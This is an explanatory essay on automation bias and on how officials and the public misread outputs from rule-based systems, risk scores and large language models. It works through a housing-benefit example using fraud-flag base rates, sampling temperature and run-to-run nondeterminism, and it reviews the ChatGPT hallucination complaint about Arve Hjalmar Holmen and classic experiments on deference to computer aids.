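# Automation bias and public misunderstanding of probabilistic AI outputs

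## Rules, risk scores and generated text: what kinds of output there are

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than its reliability and the other available evidence warrant. Early research on it dealt mostly with aircraft cockpits. The bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An *error of commission* is following an automated output that is wrong, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because a warning light came on, even though every other gauge read normal. An *error of omission* is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it, as when a pilot overlooks a failing engine because no warning light came on. A mistake does not prove bias, because someone with nothing else to go on acts sensibly in following a computer that is right 99 times in 100, even though they will sometimes be wrong.

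*Overreliance* is accepting an AI output when it is wrong. In experiments, researchers often measure it as the share of wrong outputs that people accept. *Underreliance* is rejecting an AI output when it is right. *Algorithm aversion* is a preference for human judgment over an algorithm that performs at least as well. The same person can show all three, depending on the case and the system.

How much weight an output deserves depends partly on how the machine produced it. Later surveys show that many people believe a chatbot looks up stored answers, and an official may see its text on the same screen as output from systems that work quite differently.

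### One claimant and three systems

In this imaginary example, a woman applies for a housing benefit, and the office handling her claim runs three computer systems.

The oldest system applies a fixed rule that anyone with a monthly income below £1,200 and savings below £16,000 is eligible for payment. She earns £1,150 and has £4,000 in savings, so the program returns "eligible" whenever anyone enters those figures. This is a *deterministic system*, which always gives the same output for the same input and settings, whether or not that output is correct. If a clerk types her income as £11,500, the program returns "not eligible" every time it runs with that figure. If the programmer forgot an allowance for childcare costs, every parent who depends on it gets the same wrong answer. Real programs have failed in similar ways, as later case reports show.

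The office also buys a fraud-risk score. A *risk score* is a statistical estimate of how likely an outcome is for people with a given set of recorded characteristics. A contractor built this one by fitting a model to several years of closed investigations, and recent changes of address or bank account raise or lower the score. The claimant's score is 0.15. If the score has good *calibration*, meaning that stated confidence matches the actual frequency of being right, then about 15 in every 100 people who score 0.15 are committing fraud. The score doesn't show whether she is one of the 15 or one of the 85. A trained scoring model is usually a fixed formula, so her score is 0.15 on every run. The model is deterministic even though its output is an estimate, and running it again gives an officer no new information.

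The newest system is a *large language model* (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It is a *generative model* of text, which produces new text by drawing from a learned probability distribution. The officer asks it for a one-page summary of the claimant's forty-page file. One run mentions a £900 transfer from her sister in March. Another omits the transfer, and a third describes it as a loan, which nothing in the file supports. The loan claim is a *hallucination*, a false or unsupported statement that a generative model presents as fact. All three summaries read equally smoothly, and none includes an estimate of how likely it is to be right.

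People call both the score and the summary "probabilistic", but in different senses. The score gives a probability. The software drew the summary's words from a probability distribution, so another run may produce different words, but the summary itself gives no probability. Jorgensen, Paul and Oswald (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to the Call for Evidence*, apply the word both to LLMs and to the live facial recognition that British police use to look for people on watchlists. They recommend continuous testing in the setting where the system operates, which makes sense for both. An officer still needs to know which sense is meant, because scores need to be compared with outcomes and generated text with the file. If the officer asks a chatbot for the claimant's fraud risk "as a percentage", the reply may well be "15%", but that figure is generated text, even though it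 looks like a score, and nobody knows whether it is at all calibrated until somebody tests it.

Another advantage of a fixed rule is that a person can read it. Kevin Fong, a consultant anaesthetist, told the UK Joint Committee on Human Rights' inquiry *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) that heart-tracing machines have printed their own interpretation since he qualified in 1998. He said doctors remain responsible for the reading because their training covers the technology and its limits. He doubted that this arrangement could work for algorithms when nobody can explain how they reach their answers.

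### What a fraud flag is worth

Offices usually pick a threshold and flag everyone who scores above it, rather than act on the raw scores. Suppose an office has 10,000 claimants, 1% of them are committing fraud, and the system flags 90% of the fraudulent claimants and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
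| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 flagged people, 90 are fraudulent, or about 15%. The vendor could truthfully advertise that the system catches 90% of fraud and classifies 95% of claimants correctly, yet a flagged person would still most likely be honest. This is because the base rate, the share of fraud in the whole group, is so low that the 5% of honest people who are wrongly flagged far outnumber the 90% of fraudsters who are caught. If fraud were ten times as common, the same error rates would produce 900 true flags and 450 false ones, and two in three flagged people would be fraudulent.

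The 585 flagged files are worth checking because they contain 90 frauds, whereas 585 files chosen at random would contain about six on average. The harm comes from treating a flag as a finding of fraud. An officer who stops payment to every flagged claimant makes 495 errors of commission. If he never looks closely at anyone else, he will probably also miss the remaining 10 frauds, which are errors of omission. A fairly careful reviewer might clear 198 of the 495 honest people and mistakenly clear 9 of the 90 fraudsters. Her overreliance on flags is 60% (she accepted 297 of 495 wrong ones) and her underreliance is 10% (she rejected 9 of 90 correct ones). Of the 378 people who lose their benefit after her review, 297 are honest, or nearly four in five.

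The eligibility program with the mistyped income is deterministic, but its answer is wrong every time. Probabilistic output can be reliable, as when a well-calibrated score of 0.15 accurately estimates how often an outcome occurs in a group.

### Drawing the next word

An LLM produces text one *token* at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to give every token in its vocabulary a raw score. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software selects one token and adds it to the text. The process then repeats. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different 20-token continuations, so no machine could store a prepared entry for each.

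They work through the arithmetic with four candidate tokens whose raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Their example is a customer-service agent; the same numbers will do for the claimant's file. Say that the model has written "The £900 payment in March was a" and that the candidates are "loan", "gift", "wage" and "refund". The probability of token *i*, with raw score *zᵢ*, is

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

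where *T* is a setting called *temperature* and the sum runs over all the candidates. At *T* = 1 the four exponentials are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, which add up to 19.125. Dividing each by that total gives the middle row of this table, and the other rows repeat the calculation at a lower and a higher temperature.

| Temperature | loan | gift | wage | refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
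| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

To sample, the computer generates a number between 0 and 1. At *T* = 1, a number below 0.637 selects "loan", one from there to 0.839 selects "gift", and so on. The number comes from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose output looks random, so an engineer who fixes its starting point and everything else about the run can reproduce the same text exactly. An officer typing into a chat window normally has no such control. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the particular sample that one run produces. This distinction matters to the officer because the summary on her screen is one sample and does not show that "gift" had one chance in five.

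Lower temperatures concentrate probability on the token that already has the highest score. At zero the formula would require division by zero, so software usually takes the top token every time instead, which engineers call greedy decoding. Lowering the temperature makes the text more repeatable, but makes it more accurate only if the top token is right. Suppose the £900 was a gift. The model writes "gift" about 25% of the time at temperature 2, about 20% at temperature 1, about 9% at 0.5, and never at zero, where it writes "loan" on every run. If the money had been a loan, lowering the temperature would have helped. The bank statement in the file affects the answer only through the raw scores, which temperature does not change. Hydari and Iqbal distinguish determinism from quality more generally, and add that greedy text can become repetitive.

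### Asking the same question again

Even at temperature zero, commercial chatbots do not always give the same answer to the same prompt. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives a total of 1,001. An LLM does a huge number of such sums. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab showed in September 2025 that batching is the main cause of the varying answers. A provider processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch changes with traffic, which changes the order of the sums. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ.

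Hardware also affects how much the output varies. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found generally more variation when four graphics processors shared the work than when two did, and reports that higher numerical precision largely removes rounding as a cause. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that these effects may also change performance at temperatures above zero, because they shift the token probabilities themselves. Exact repeatability is achievable, but it makes the system somewhat slower. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* calls it a tractable engineering problem, and an office that needed it could ask its supplier for it.

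An LLM asked the same question repeatedly can change its answer, not just its wording. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three LLMs which side should win in 500 US federal appeals cases in which one judge had dissented. Another model had condensed each case into five paragraphs and changed the names. The researchers asked each question 20 times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 named different winners on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert compared contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis; the answers differed in how much weight they gave each argument. The cases were chosen to be hard, a single differing answer in 20 counted as instability, and the models date from 2024.

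Newer models seem to answer more consistently on easier material. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) collected ten responses to each of 270 questions about online security and privacy, and checked whether the ten agreed in substance. They did on 97.4% of the questions for Llama 4, 97.0% for GPT 5.5, 94.4% for Gemini 3.1, 92.2% for Claude 4.7 and 89.6% for Qwen 3. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) had eight models judge the persuasiveness of online arguments in three runs, and seven were highly stable. GPT-5.5 gave the same judgment in all three runs on 89.8% of items, while MiniMax-M2.5, the exception, did so on 58.5%.

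Models are less consistent when they make graded judgments about people, which are closer to a caseworker's judgments. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) tested 19 model configurations on healthcare scenarios ten times each, with answers on five- or seven-point scales. For a typical configuration, the most common answer came up in 63% to 84% of runs, depending on the question. Averages can also hide questions that a model answers inconsistently. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) asked questions involving people's race, gender and other attributes 20 times each, and every model answered some questions the same way all 20 times. But on its least stable question, Llama 3 gave its most frequent answer in only 35% of runs, and Gemma-3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 55%. The studies use different measures, so their percentages should not be ranked against each other, and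 none of them tested benefit files.

An officer might reasonably check a summary by running it twice. Disagreement between the versions is a good reason to open the file, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment, Claude 3.5 agreed with the actual court 52.9% of the time and GPT-4o 53.9%, a difference within the margin of error, although GPT-4o gave inconsistent answers to four times as many questions. (Scores not far above 50% are about what one would expect where judges themselves had split.) *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from running agents, LLM systems that carry out a series of actions, repeatedly on the same tasks. GPT-5 was correct 85.9% of the time on tasks where its behaviour was consistent and 53.1% where it varied. For Gemini 3 Pro the figures were 86.5% and 41.2%, so about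 one consistent answer in seven was still wrong for both models. Part of the gap arises because hard tasks produce both inconsistency and error, but for three of the four models some association remained after controlling for difficulty.

### When a chatbot searches first

Lin lists the belief that an LLM is a giant lookup table among his six misconceptions, but grants that it is partly true because models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text, especially boilerplate and famous lines. Most output, though, recombines patterns from many sources. He distinguishes three places where information can be stored. *Parametric memory* is the information training stores in the model's numerical weights, a lossy and biased compression of the training text. *Contextual memory* is whatever the current input contains, including the conversation so far. *External memory* is material outside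 the model, such as user profiles, document stores and logs, which the product can insert into the input.

With retrieval, the product sends a query to a search engine or document store and copies the passages it finds into the model's input. The model then generates an answer from the enlarged text. On FreshQA, a test of factual questions, Lin reports that retrieval improved GPT-4's factual accuracy by 32.6% to 49.0% over the same model without it. Retrieval also lets the reader check an answer by opening the cited page, whereas an answer generated from the weights alone has no particular page to check. The officer can check the claimant's summary in the same way, because the forty pages in the model's input are also in her cabinet, and she can look for the sister's transfer there herself.

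The belief that a chatbot looks things up is thus partly right about a chatbot with search, but the model still generates the final answer. The search may return a bad page, and the model may omit or distort what a good page contains. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, recalls that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview cited as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. The story was a real document, and the search had retrieved it correctly. Shao expects false statements to persist as long as models work by predicting the next word, even where retrieval makes such statements rarer.

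### The Holmen complaint

In August 2024, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was, according to Silicon UK. The answer described a father whose two sons, aged seven and ten, had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. *AI hallucinations* (2025), by the data-protection organisation noyb, reports that ChatGPT said Holmen had been convicted of murdering two of his children, had tried to kill a third and had received 21 years in prison. None of that had happened, but the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with the Norwegian regulator.

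A person who thinks of ChatGPT as a database can easily infer from the correct, checkable details in such an answer that the rest probably comes from the same record. That inference fails for generated text because each phrase is a likely continuation of the preceding text, and the same process can produce true and false phrases in the same tone. Holmen told noyb that what frightened him most was that somebody could read the story and believe it.

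The cause remains unknown, and retellings often omit the gaps in the evidence. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* notes that noyb released a screenshot but kept the full conversation private, and that Holmen had already asked about his brother in the same chat. noyb says that ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats was off. If so, the accurate details came either from the model's weights or from something earlier in that conversation, and outsiders cannot tell which. noyb searched newspaper archives and found no murder case linked to the name, which makes a simple confusion with a namesake less likely. It also says that other accounts could reproduce the answer, but it has not published proof. The Decoder tried ChatGPT and four other chatbots and could not reproduce it. Lin's distinction helps in interpreting that failure. The screenshot is a single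 sample, so it cannot show how probable the accusation was. The later attempts cannot show that it was a rare output either, because they were few, lacked the original conversation and may have used changed models.

noyb reports that ChatGPT now searches the web when a user asks who somebody is, and that the murder story has since stopped. Whatever in the weights contributed to it may still be there. In a database, a clerk corrects the false entry and every later query returns the correction. An LLM has no single entry to correct. When noyb asked OpenAI in 2024 to fix a public figure's date of birth, the company, by noyb's account, replied that it could not correct the data and could only block it on certain prompts. Canadian privacy regulators, reporting on 6 May 2026 on the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, found that OpenAI had given users too little notice that answers might be inaccurate.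 As Mondaq's *Canadian Privacy Regulators Publish Findings And Guidance On OpenAI Privacy Compliance* summarises the findings, the company had also failed to provide an accessible way for people to correct or delete their personal information.

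## Why people defer to computers, and how a wrong idea of the machine could matter

Holmen feared that somebody would believe what ChatGPT had written about him. Most theories of why a reader might believe it predate chatbots and come from research on pilots, ships' crews and factory operators. Some attribute the error to the person's attention, others to their trust, assumptions about machines or handling of probabilities. Deference can also be sensible, because checking takes time and most outputs may be right.

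### Divided attention

One early explanation was *complacency*, in which a self-satisfied operator stops watching a machine closely. To decide how much watching was enough, researchers borrowed the Nyquist–Shannon theorem from signal processing (Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, 2025, *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*). Under that theorem, a varying signal can be reconstructed only if it is sampled at more than twice its highest frequency. If the fastest swing on a dial takes a minute, the operator has to look more than twice a minute. By this standard, an operator who looks that often but still misses a fault is unlucky rather than complacent.

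In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias. Researchers had mostly treated these as separate problems, but Parasuraman and Manzey argued that attention was central to both. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for their attention. Both problems appeared in experts and novices. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias.

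On this theory, an officer with sixty files and a ringing phone will miss more errors than one with six files, whatever either believes about computers. A smaller caseload should help the busier officer, while a lecture on how an LLM works should make little difference. The theory fits an officer who never opened the bank statement. It doesn't explain as well why an officer would read the statement, see the word "gift" and still copy "loan" from the summary, unless she looked at the page without taking it in.

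### False alarms and misplaced trust

In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation *misuse* and neglect of it *disuse*. They used *abuse* for cases where designers or managers automate a task without regard for the people who have to work with the machine, and thought this could promote both misuse and disuse. A manager who has an LLM write the summaries and leaves the officers to catch its mistakes may be an example of abuse, since the officers' job is then whatever the software does not do.

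They named false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and said these often arise because designers ignore how rare the hazard is when they set the threshold. In the housing office's fraud example, 495 of the 585 flags are false. An officer who spends her weeks clearing honest people may start closing flagged files unread, including some of the 90 that are fraudulent. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* calls this the cry-wolf effect. Designers typically set thresholds low because they assume a missed hazard does more harm than a false alarm. The same paper cites Sorkin and Woods, who showed that a person with an alarm may outperform a person alone only when false alarms are fairly rare.

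Operators sometimes rely on automation too much and sometimes too little. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of each. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, likewise note that both errors are common.

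Lee and See explain both failures in terms of trust, which they define as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. People's beliefs about a machine shape how much they trust it, trust shapes whether they intend to rely on it, and they act on that intention if circumstances allow. An officer who trusts a tool, for example, may have no time to open it. Trust that exceeds what the machine can do leads to misuse, and trust that falls short leads to disuse. Lee and See call a good match between trust and capability "calibration", which differs from the calibration of a score, where the score has to match a frequency.

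Trust should also have what they call specificity, meaning that it attaches to a particular function and not to the whole system. An officer who has seen the eligibility program apply the rules correctly for ten years may extend that trust to the LLM summary on the same screen, even though her experience with the program is not evidence of whether the summary is accurate.

Lee and See list three kinds of information that trust can rest on: what the machine has achieved so far (performance), how it works (process) and what its designers built it for (purpose). People also infer one from another, so a wrong idea of how the machine works could give them a wrong idea of how well it performs. An officer who thinks that the LLM looks up the claimant's record will expect it to be about as accurate as a lookup. Experience could correct her, but only if she learns of the errors, because those she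 fails to check look to her like successes.

A trusting person does not necessarily misplace that trust. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, but say the idea needs more research.

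It is also not enough to rely on a machine at the right overall rate. Mikhaylova and colleagues describe a widely accepted standard under which a person should follow a system that is right 80% of the time in about 80% of cases. They object that the person also needs to know in which cases to follow it. Simple arithmetic supports their objection. Suppose an officer has 100 yes-or-no decisions, follows the system in 80 picked at random and does the opposite in the other 20. She will be right in about 64 of the first group and 4 of the second, or 68 in all. If she had followed the system every time, she would have been right in 80.

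### The assumption that machines are objective

In the 2008 chapter *The MAIN Model*, Sundar proposed that people use mental shortcuts to judge the credibility of digital material. One of them, the *machine heuristic*, is the assumption that a machine's output is objective because a machine produced it. If people use this shortcut, they should believe the same sentence more readily when they think a computer wrote it.

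Many experiments on automated journalism have tested whether crediting an article to a machine changes how readers judge it. *The effects of AI attribution, source priming, and story topic* (2025) reports that readers preferred articles credited to a machine in some earlier experiments and articles credited to human authors in others, while in still others the credit made little difference.

One reason may be that people hold opposite assumptions about machines. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (Molina and Sundar, 2022) distinguishes a positive heuristic, that machines are more accurate and precise than people, from a negative one, that machines cannot make nuanced subjective judgments. An officer who holds both might accept a computer's calculation of income but dismiss its opinion on whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment.

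However, because the theory includes two opposite heuristics, it can explain almost any result after the fact. To draw a prediction from it that could turn out to be false, researchers must first measure what each person assumes about machines. *Machine heuristic* (2024) reports the development of a seven-item questionnaire for this purpose. It also found that people's descriptions of machines fell into six groups: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex.

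The effect may also be fading as AI becomes ordinary. *Normalizing AI* (Jung, Piercy and Spence, 2026) found that people recognised whether a source was human or AI but did not systematically judge the two differently. A difference appeared only among people who scored high on the machine heuristic. That result came from a post hoc analysis, so a new study would need to confirm it.

### Forgetting how rare fraud is

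Mikhaylova and colleagues propose that overreliance is often a case of *base-rate neglect*, the well-documented tendency to ignore how common something is when judging a particular case. A flag is a piece of evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how far it should move an officer from the base rate:

P(fraud | flag) = recall × P(fraud) / [recall × P(fraud) + false-positive rate × P(honest)]

Recall is the share of fraudulent claims that the system flags. With the housing office's figures, the rule gives 0.90 × 0.01 / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99), or 15%, the same result as counting the flagged files.

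People can go wrong here in two ways. They may treat fraud and honesty as equally likely to begin with, which gives 95%. Or they may confuse the chance that a fraudster gets a flag with the chance that a flagged person is a fraudster, which gives 90%. Psychologists call this second error the inverse fallacy. This table shows the same calculation for offices where fraud is more common.

| Share of claimants who are fraudulent | Correct chance that a flagged person is fraudulent | If she assumes even odds | If she commits the inverse fallacy |
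|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 95% | 90% |
| 10% | 67% | 95% | 90% |
| 90% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

The last two columns never change because the theory makes a testable prediction that an officer's belief in a flag should barely change when researchers change the base rate and tell her so. The bottom row shows that base-rate neglect can also make people trust a flag slightly too little, so it differs from overreliance. Mikhaylova and colleagues propose the idea but have not yet tested it.

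Earlier research found that when people are asked how likely an outcome is, they tend to answer an easier question about how good the evidence looks. An office that asks its staff how confident they are in a decision will therefore not find out whether they considered the base rate of fraud. To find out, it would have to ask them for the probability of fraud.

The correction applies to flags. A well-calibrated score of 0.15 already accounts for how rare fraud is among the office's claimants, so an officer would be wrong to lower it again for that reason. The theory is also of little help with an LLM's summary, which has no known recall or false-positive rate.

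### When it pays not to check

All these theories treat deference as a lapse, but somebody with accurate beliefs and full attention might still accept an output unchecked. A check is worth making when

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *e* is the chance that the output is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check finds the error, *L* is the loss that finding it averts and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose that 5% of the office's LLM summaries contain a serious error, that reading the file finds 80% of those errors, and that the reading takes £30 worth of the reviewer's time and effort. If an error would cost the claimant £10,000, the check is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × £10,000 = £400, and the reviewer should plainly make it.

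Now suppose the reviewer herself would lose only £200 if an error came to light, perhaps through a missed bonus. The check is then worth £8 to her but costs £30, so she skips it. The rules on who is held responsible for errors help determine how much she would lose.

| The reviewer | *e* | *d* | *L* | Value of the check | At a cost of £30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the claimant's loss | 0.05 | 0.8 | £10,000 | £400 | Checks |
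| Counts only her own loss | 0.05 | 0.8 | £200 | £8 | Skips |
| Counts the claimant's loss but thinks that one summary in 1,000 is wrong | 0.001 | 0.8 | £10,000 | £8 | Skips |
| Counts only her own loss but notices something odd in the summary | 0.40 | 0.8 | £200 | £64 | Checks |

A reviewer who never checks the files accepts all 50 wrong summaries in 1,000, so a researcher would measure her overreliance at 100%. Checking every file would have cost £30,000 and prevented £400,000 of losses to claimants. She may know all this and still not check if she counts only her own loss. Her choice is then rational for her, though bad for the claimants, and incentives alone have produced behaviour that looks exactly like a bias.

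The reviewer who thinks errors are fifty times rarer than they are behaves the same way for a different reason. She cares about the claimant and would check if she knew the true error rate. The self-interested reviewer already believes the true rate, so telling her would change nothing. To get her to check routine files, the office would have to raise her own stake above £750 (the £30 cost of checking divided by 0.04) or make checking cheaper.

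The bottom row of the table gives another way to tell calculation from bias. A reviewer who is weighing whether checking is worth the effort should check more when something looks wrong, since a visible oddity raises *e*. If she approves odd summaries as readily as ordinary ones, even with the file one click away and plenty of time, incentives are a poor explanation. The test is imperfect, because a reviewer with little to gain may not read closely enough to notice the oddity.

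When little is at stake, it can be right for everybody to skip checking a computer's output. If an error could at worst delay a £100 payment by a day, it wouldn't be worth anyone spending £30 to look for it.

### Five beliefs that might cause mistakes

A wrong idea of the machine could affect this calculation at several points. Each row of the next table is a hypothesis about the officer with the forty-page file.

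| What she believes | The mistake it should cause |
|---|---|
| The chatbot retrieved its answer from a record | She does not open the source |
| A risk score is a finding about this claimant | She treats the score as proof of what the woman did and stops looking at her circumstances |
| The same answer twice is independent confirmation | She runs the summary again instead of reading the file |
| Fluent or confident wording shows measured accuracy | She checks the hesitant summaries and passes the smooth ones |
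| The chatbot's account of its own answer is a record of what happened | She copies that account into the case notes as the reason for the decision |

Believing that a chatbot retrieves its answers should lower her estimate of *e*. Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025) point out in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* that training does not preserve access to sources, so the user has to check the answer. Someone who thinks the answer came from a record has less reason to check it. The belief may do no harm if the chatbot has searched first and shows its links, and she opens them.

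Treating repetition as confirmation inflates her estimate of *d*, because she thinks rerunning the summary is a good way to find errors. Two independent sources that are each wrong 5% of the time would both be wrong in only 0.25% of cases. But two runs of one LLM share the same weights and the same file, so their errors tend to coincide. In the £900 payment example, at temperature 1, two runs agree on "loan" with probability 0.637², or about 0.41, and on "gift" with probability 0.202², or about 0.04. Of the pairs that agree, 87% agree on "loan". That is also the probability of "loan" at temperature 0.5, because squaring the probabilities and rescaling them has the same effect as halving the temperature. If the money was a gift, waiting for two matching answers raises the probability of the wrong answer "loan" from 64% to 87%.

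The chatbot's explanations of its own output need care for a similar reason. Suppose the officer asks why the summary calls the payment a loan, and the chatbot replies that page 17 of the file describes it as one. That reply is also generated text. It may be correct, and she can check page 17, but it is not a log, which would be a separate record, kept by the product, of which passages went into the model's input.

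### Showing that the belief causes the mistake

A survey might find that people who believe chatbots look up their answers check fewer sources. That would be weak evidence that the belief causes them to check less, because they might also be busier, less experienced with chatbots or less worried about the consequences. A better test would change only the belief.

Researchers could assign officers at random to three groups. The first would get a short lesson explaining that a chatbot generates its text, the second a plain warning that about one summary in twenty contains a serious error, and the third a lesson of the same length on an unrelated subject. All three groups would then review the same summaries, some with planted errors, under the same time limit and for the same pay. The researchers would need to confirm that the chatbot lesson had changed what people believed, and then count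 how often each group opened the file, accepted wrong summaries and rejected right ones.

The belief in retrieval would look like a cause of overreliance if the lesson led people to open the file more often and accept fewer errors, without rejecting more correct summaries. If they rejected correct and incorrect summaries alike, the lesson would only have replaced overreliance with underreliance. If the plain warning worked just as well, people would seem to need the error rate more than an explanation of how the machine works. If neither the lesson nor the warning had any effect, but a lighter caseload or a larger personal stake did, attention or incentives would be the better explanation.

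Researchers would need a separate version of the experiment for each of the other beliefs. For risk scores, they could teach people what a score of 0.15 means for a group and see whether they then look more closely at the individual's circumstances. A lesson on retrieval should not change how people interpret scores. If it does, it has probably made them warier of computers in general. For repeated answers, researchers could teach people that two runs share errors and see whether they stop rerunning the summary and open the file.

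The effect of confident wording is harder to isolate, because it may persuade people without changing how accurate they think the system is. Lee and See cite research in which computers that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this" tended to appeal to dominant users, while more tentative phrasing tended to appeal to submissive ones. An experimenter would have to vary the wording and the reported accuracy separately, and ask people how often they expected the system to be right.

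A false belief can also lead people to reject good output. An officer who thinks of the chatbot as a database may take two differently worded summaries as a sign that it is broken, and stop using it even if both are correct.

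## Experiments with conventional decision aids and predictive algorithms

In early experiments on automation bias, researchers gave only some participants a computer aid and made it fail at chosen moments, but didn't try to change participants' ideas about machines. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) used this design with a simulated flight in *Does automation bias decision-making?* and reported that people without an aid outperformed people who had a very reliable but imperfect one.

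### A simulated flight with an imperfect aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes in more detail what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep two symbols lined up, which took most of their attention. They also had to press one button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map and another whenever a gauge entered its red zone. If they missed this, the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds.

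Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding to them. The experimenters warned the students that the aid could miss events or give faulty instructions, and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. It gave no message for six and the wrong instruction for the other six.

| | Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
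|---|---|---|---|
| Aid worked | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid failed | 12 | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events for which it gave no message, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six (65%). Only one student never followed a wrong instruction, and 23% followed all six.

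The unaided students had the same events and the same joystick and caught nearly all of the events, so the aid must explain most of the gap between the groups. Without this comparison, the 41% could have meant that the events were difficult to see or that the joystick left no time for anything else. Errors of commission cannot be compared this way, because nobody can obey a wrong instruction without an aid to give one. For these errors, the evidence of bias is that students followed the aid when instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

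The published abstract's claim that unaided people did better is true only for the events on which the aid failed. Over all 100 events, the aided group did better, gaining about 11 correct responses when the aid worked and losing about 6 when it failed. If students had behaved the same way at any failure rate, the aid would have stopped helping once it failed on about 20% of events. That calculation counts every event equally, but in a real cockpit missing one engine fire could matter more than any number of markers.

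The aided students scored almost exactly the 88 that the aid would have scored alone. If they had done as well as the unaided group where the aid failed, they would have scored about 95.

The students did not seem to overrate the aid, either. It announced 94% of events, but they estimated 81% on average, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount. This fits poorly with the idea that people rely on a machine too much because they overestimate its accuracy. However, the students gave these estimates after the flights, and may have trusted the aid more before they saw it fail. Those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

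In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka compared 48 people working alone with 48 pairs, in which the co-pilot watched the same displays while doing multiplication problems. The pairs made about as many errors of each kind as the individuals. Telling participants about automation bias beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not affect how many events they missed.

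Aviation Today (2000) describes a related simulation with professional pilots, who are less likely than students in a laboratory to err through lack of flying skill. The pilots received a false engine-fire message after the experimenters had reminded them that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all of them shut the engine down, although they said afterwards that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire. The magazine also mentions a separate study in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists.

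### Aversion and appreciation

Other researchers found that people rejected algorithms that would have served them better. In *Algorithm aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had first watched the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. This was because they lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

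Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported what looks like the opposite in *Algorithm appreciation*. People gave more weight to the same advice when they thought that it came from an algorithm than when they thought that it came from a person. Studies of this kind measure the *weight of advice*:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a housing officer guesses that a tenant owes £600 in rent, then revises her estimate to £700 after an algorithm suggests £1,000. She has moved £100 of the £400 distance, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.25. If a colleague had suggested £1,000 and she had moved only to £660, the weight would have been 0.15. A researcher would record the greater weight on the algorithm's advice as algorithm appreciation.

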